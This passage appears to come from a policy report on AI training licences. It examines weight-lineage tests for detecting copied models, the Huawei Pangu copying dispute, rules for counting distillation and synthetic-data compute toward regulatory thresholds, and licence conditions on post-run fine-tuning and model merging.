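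The inspector can set the false-alarm rate in advance. With a cut-off of one in a million, the test wrongly links about one in a million unrelated pairs. This holds only if the starting weights are random and the training method treats the hidden units alike. It would fail for models that start from the fixed patterns described earlier, because two such models could share the same starting weights even if neither was copied from the other.

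Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the vectors that represent tokens. They find the rotation that best turns one model's vectors into the other's, then score how close that rotation is to a simple reordering of the numbers in each vector. If each vector has n numbers and the score is c, the p-value is at most about

p = n! × e^(−c²/2)

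The factor n! accounts for the number of possible orderings. An exact copy gets the maximum score, c = n. For the Llama model, n is 16,384, and p becomes tiny once c passes about 540, or 3% of the maximum. Related models can score around 40% of the maximum.

On a public benchmark, this method classified every pair correctly. Several older methods did worse, and one detected only 63% of related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

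### After heavy further training

A developer that copies an old model will usually train it much further. The first result below comes from Zhu and colleagues and the others from Zhang and Goldstein:

| What happened after the copying | Models | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 750 billion more tokens | Llama 2 7B → Llemma 7B | Below 10^−307 |
| Removing layers and units | Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 3.2 1B | 10^−6,918 |
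| Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts | Qwen1.5 1.8B → Qwen1.5-MoE | 10^−361,049 |
| New token vectors and 12 billion tokens of training | Qwen2.5 0.5B → retrained version | 10^−20,806 |

The 750 billion tokens were 37.5% of Llama 2's original training data. The developer in the earlier example, which brings in a checkpoint trained on 11.7 trillion tokens and trains it on 3.9 trillion more, adds 33%. The test would therefore probably expose that developer, although nobody has published a result for a model of that size.

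A large change of subject doesn't remove the trace either. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on web text, then continued training it on either children's stories or computer code. They compared the results with models that started from another seed but had the same later training. Their method correctly identified the original model's descendants in both cases, while several older methods mostly responded to how similar the training data was.

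### Attempts to hide the copying

A developer could shuffle the hidden units of the old model before loading it. The pairing between the two models' units would then no longer follow the original order, so the basic test by Zhu and colleagues would not detect the reuse.

Zhu and colleagues' second test works even if a developer has shuffled the model's hidden units. In models like Llama, each hidden unit combines the results of two matrices, so a developer who shuffles one matrix has to shuffle the other in the same way. The test pairs the units of one model with those of the other twice, once using each matrix, and checks whether the two pairings agree, as they do if the models are related. The researchers also replaced each of a model's 32 feed-forward layers in turn with a new one trained from scratch to imitate it, and the test still detected the relationship every time. The test has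 no mathematical guarantee of its false-alarm rate, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs of models looked like ordinary p-values.

Adding noise damages a model more than it hides the model's origin. When Zhang and Goldstein added random noise as large as the weights to the token vectors of a 3-billion-weight Llama model, its score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 54% to 26%, about the level of guessing. The similarity score was still 99% of the maximum.

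More elaborate disguises may go undetected. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of rotations could escape their method. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite attacks that defeated fingerprints previously thought robust, and recommend combining several kinds of test so that a disguise has to evade all of them.

### What the tests need

The tests require the weights of both models. The inspector can run them inside the trusted cluster, so the developer doesn't have to reveal its new model, but someone has to supply the suspected ancestor. If the weights are public, this is easy. Bin Adil and Aamir provide a database of samples from 37 well-known models, and checking a 7-billion-weight model against it takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer. They tested the tool on 13 related pairs and 107 unrelated ones and made no false accusations. (With only 107 unrelated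 pairs, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%.)

A licensed developer is more likely to copy its own unpublished models. The licence could require it to keep all models above a certain size that it has trained and make them available for comparison. A model trained secretly would be missing from that collection, and comparing the finished model with other models would not reveal that the developer had copied it.

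The inspector can get around this problem by regenerating W0 and testing whether the finished model descends from it. In an experiment by Zhang and Goldstein, models with the same seed were still recognisably related after training on different data, while models with different seeds were not. These models had 291 million weights and trained on up to 12 billion tokens, or about 41 per weight. The Llama run used about 39 per weight, so the trace of W0 might well survive there too.

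If the finished model showed no relation to W0, the developer would have to explain why. A match would support the training record even if the inspector had no earlier model to compare against. A few layers could still have been copied from elsewhere, so the inspector should run the test on each layer.

Lineage tests also have trouble showing which model descends from which. With their test, Zhu and colleagues can't tell whether one of two related models descends from the other or both descend from a third. Dated checkpoint hashes can often settle this.

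An inspector who can only send questions to a model gets much weaker evidence than one who can examine its weights. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) considers the common case in which the owner of an original model has its weights but can reach the suspect model only through an online service. In one dispute in 2024, researchers asked a suspect model to read rare ancient Chinese inscriptions that the original had learned from special data. Such a test can be persuasive, but Zhang and Goldstein point out that unrelated models often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions. A regulator that issues licences should insist on access to the weights.

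### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

On 4 July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of making its model Pangu Pro MoE by enlarging Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and continuing to train it. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights, while Qwen2.5-14B is a dense model with 14 billion. Huawei says it trained Pangu from scratch.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measures how widely the weights are spread in each layer's four attention matrices. This gives a curve for each matrix type, with one point per layer. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most other pairs of models were between 0.3 and 0.7. The two models' feed-forward matrices also looked similar. For comparison, the paper shows that Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba openly built from a smaller dense model, kept curves similar to that model's.

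Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and contained important innovations of its own. Huawei's technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), describes one of these, a way of grouping the experts to spread the work evenly across chips.

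The accusers had also found a copyright notice from the Qwen team in Huawei's code. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's* (Zhang, 2025) reports Huawei's reply that it followed open-source licences and marked borrowed code as they required. Some commentators argued that the spread of the weights was not enough to establish copying. Alibaba had not commented at that point.

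The copyright notice is weak evidence of copied weights, because a company can lawfully reuse code and still train its own weights. Huawei's new architecture is weak evidence against copying, because a developer can put old attention weights into a new design. The correlation is stronger evidence of copying, but it uses only one number per layer for each matrix type. Neighbouring layers often have similar values, so the layers are not fully independent data points. A test that compares thousands of individual units in each layer would be much more convincing.

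Researchers disagree about how reliable the group's method is. It was 99.6% accurate in the benchmark that Zhang and Goldstein used, but *Who Built This Model?* (2026), a later study of lineage tests, argues that existing fingerprints often fail to tell models apart.

The dispute remains unresolved. The group's analysis was deleted from GitHub, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, although an archived copy survives. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu among models of "unclear origin". Digitimes' *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* reports that anonymous internal posts later alleged further training on competitors' models, but mentions no independent finding. If Huawei had used a joint seed and kept a record of checkpoint hashes, it could have answered the accusation by letting a neutral expert regenerate the starting weights and repeat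 the first few segments of training.

### How a fresh model can use an old model's computing

Suppose a developer has a licence for 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer starts a model of Llama's size from fresh weights and trains it at a single site on 3.9 trillion tokens of text, all of which the Llama model generated beforehand.

Writing text takes about two operations per weight per token, because the model only runs forwards. The computing behind the new model is:

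| Work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the new model | 6 × 405 billion × 3.9 trillion | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Writing the text | 2 × 405 billion × 3.9 trillion | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Training the old model | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Total | | 5.1 × 10^25 |

The developer has met both licence conditions, and every test of the weights will correctly show a fresh start. Zhu and colleagues explicitly treat a distilled model as independent of its teacher (the older model that supplies the text) if the two began from different random weights. But the new model may have learned things from its teacher's explanations and worked solutions that would otherwise have taken far more training.

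How much the teacher helps varies greatly. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion weights from 45% to 68% on a set of school mathematics problems. This took about 2% of the model's original training compute. Earlier models had needed about 34 billion weights to reach 80%. However, Erben and colleagues note that small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects.

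### Which computing to count

Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, an explanatory passage, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards training compute. In the example, counting the compute used to write the text would raise the total to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold of 10^25.

Erben and colleagues would usually leave this work out of the count. They propose counting computation only if it directly updates the final model's weights or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Generating text that a developer could reuse for any other model does neither. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the recital. Their study was written for the Joint Research Centre and does not represent the Commission's position.

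Their rule changes if the teacher takes part in the training. In one common form of distillation, the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, and the new model learns to match these probabilities. Erben and colleagues would then count the teacher's forward passes, but not its earlier training. With the same teacher and the same number of tokens, the total would be 1.3 × 10^25 rather than 9.5 × 10^24, so the developer could get below the threshold by having the teacher write text instead.

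Aguirre would count all the computing behind a model. The accounting rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* include the computing used to prepare its data and to train any teacher models, including a teacher's own teacher. The count goes back no further than the point where a human significantly changed the material, and it excludes discarded trial models.

| Rule | FLOP counted in the example | Above 10^25? |
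|---|---|---|
| Count only the licensed run | 9.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Erben and colleagues, with text written beforehand | 9.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Erben and colleagues, with probabilities supplied during training | 1.3 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Recital 111, counting the writing of the text | 1.3 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Aguirre | 5.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

### Can anyone apply such a rule?

Aguirre's rule comes closest to measuring what a regulator worried about inherited abilities wants to know, but it is hard to limit. Training a model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes only 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. If the Llama model wrote even a small part of that text, the rule would add all 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the Llama model's own training. Every other model that used the same teacher would get the same addition, however little it learned. Much recent web text also comes from AI models, so the rule could add the training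 compute of dozens of older models to an ordinary new model's total.

Erben and colleagues add that nobody can reliably work out how much of a teacher model's training ended up in a student's abilities. A developer that buys text from another company may not know how much computing was used to train the teacher. It is also hard to tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote, let alone which model.

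Aguirre's exception for significant human changes removes some of these cases, although an inspector would need a definition of "significant". A regulator could also ignore teachers that supplied less than a set share of the tokens, or allow text that provably predates capable language models. The aim is to find models that may have inherited dangerous abilities, so it doesn't matter much if several students count the same teacher. But a rule that put thousands of tiny models above the threshold would be useless, so small models would need an exemption.

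Large amounts of teacher-written text are easier to check. The developer has already committed to its training data and can be required to state where each part came from. At the chip speeds Meta achieved in training, writing 3.9 trillion tokens with the Llama model would take at least 2.2 million H100-hours, or over five days on the full Llama cluster. The real figure would probably be much higher, because chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train. Such a job should appear in the developer's chip logs or cloud bills. The inspector could also ask for the prompts and random seeds behind a sample of the text and have the teacher write it again.

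Unusually good performance for the declared compute is another clue that a model had help from earlier ones. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating such cases, though a better training method would also improve performance.

For a licence, it seems best to record separate figures for the licensed run, the writing of synthetic text and the training of known teacher models. The regulator could then set a firm limit on the run, which it can measure well, and use the other two figures to decide how carefully to test the model's abilities. Banning all synthetic text would be a simpler rule, but it would be hard to enforce and costly for developers.

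### Changes after the run

The licence covers a file with a known hash. After the run, the developer can copy that file to another data centre and train it further, and the original inspection would not reveal this.

Some training after the main run is routine. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of Llama's fine-tuning, in which the model learned from examples of good answers, took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the original run. Other developers use much more. Erben and colleagues also cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on training after the main run. If later training made up 20% of the Llama model's total compute, it would add 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP to the original run, as much as one of the four sites contributed in the earlier example.

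The amount of computing used in training is also an imperfect guide to how much a model changes. One later training stage of Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama 3.1 405B, used only about 5 × 10^20 FLOP but raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

A developer can also merge the licensed model with others by averaging their weights. Suppose two teams each train a copy of the licensed model, and the developer combines the results. For two of the weights, the numbers might be:

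| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed model | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Version A | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| Version B | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| Merged model | 1.07 | 2.06 |

The merged weights differ from the licensed model's by 0.07 and 0.06. That is 70% of version A's change and 30% of version B's, so the mixture was 70% A and 30% B. Bin Adil and Aamir apply the same idea to about 500,000 sampled weights for each type of matrix. In one public merge, their estimates were within 0.011 of the published proportions. The method needs samples from all the models in the mixture, and further training after the merge makes the result less clear.

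Erben and colleagues would count a shared base model once and add the separate training of each version. If versions A and B each took 10^24 FLOP on top of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP Llama run, the merged model's total would be 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. For a model assembled from several existing models as experts, they would count only the largest. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP, and they acknowledge that a developer could use this to hide computing. A licence should instead add up all the separate training.

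A condition on later changes could read:

The developer may release only the licensed model or a version it has registered. For each version, the developer records the hashes of all the models it started from, the data, the site and the operations used. Further training above 1% of the original run requires approval, as does any merge with a model from outside the licence.

The 1% limit is only an example. It would allow Llama's ordinary fine-tuning without a new application, but not extensive reinforcement learning, which would need the second type of licence described earlier. The limit has to apply to all later changes together, or the developer could make a hundred changes of 1% each. The regulator might also test a version's abilities if a short training run changed its results a lot.

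Inspectors would need to compare the registered hashes with the files on the machines that serve customers. Many companies serve a compressed copy with fewer bits per weight, which has a different hash. If the developer declares the compression program, inspectors can run it on the registered model and compare the output with the served copy. A similarity test can also help. Bin Adil and Aamir found that a compressed version of one model had a similarity of 0.998 to its original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape.

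If the hashes don't match, a lineage test can show whether the served model still descends from the licensed one, but not how much further training it has had. To determine that, the inspector needs the record of the later training and must repeat parts of it, as with the original run.

These conditions bind only the developer. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can train them further, so the regulator has to decide before publication whether to accept that.
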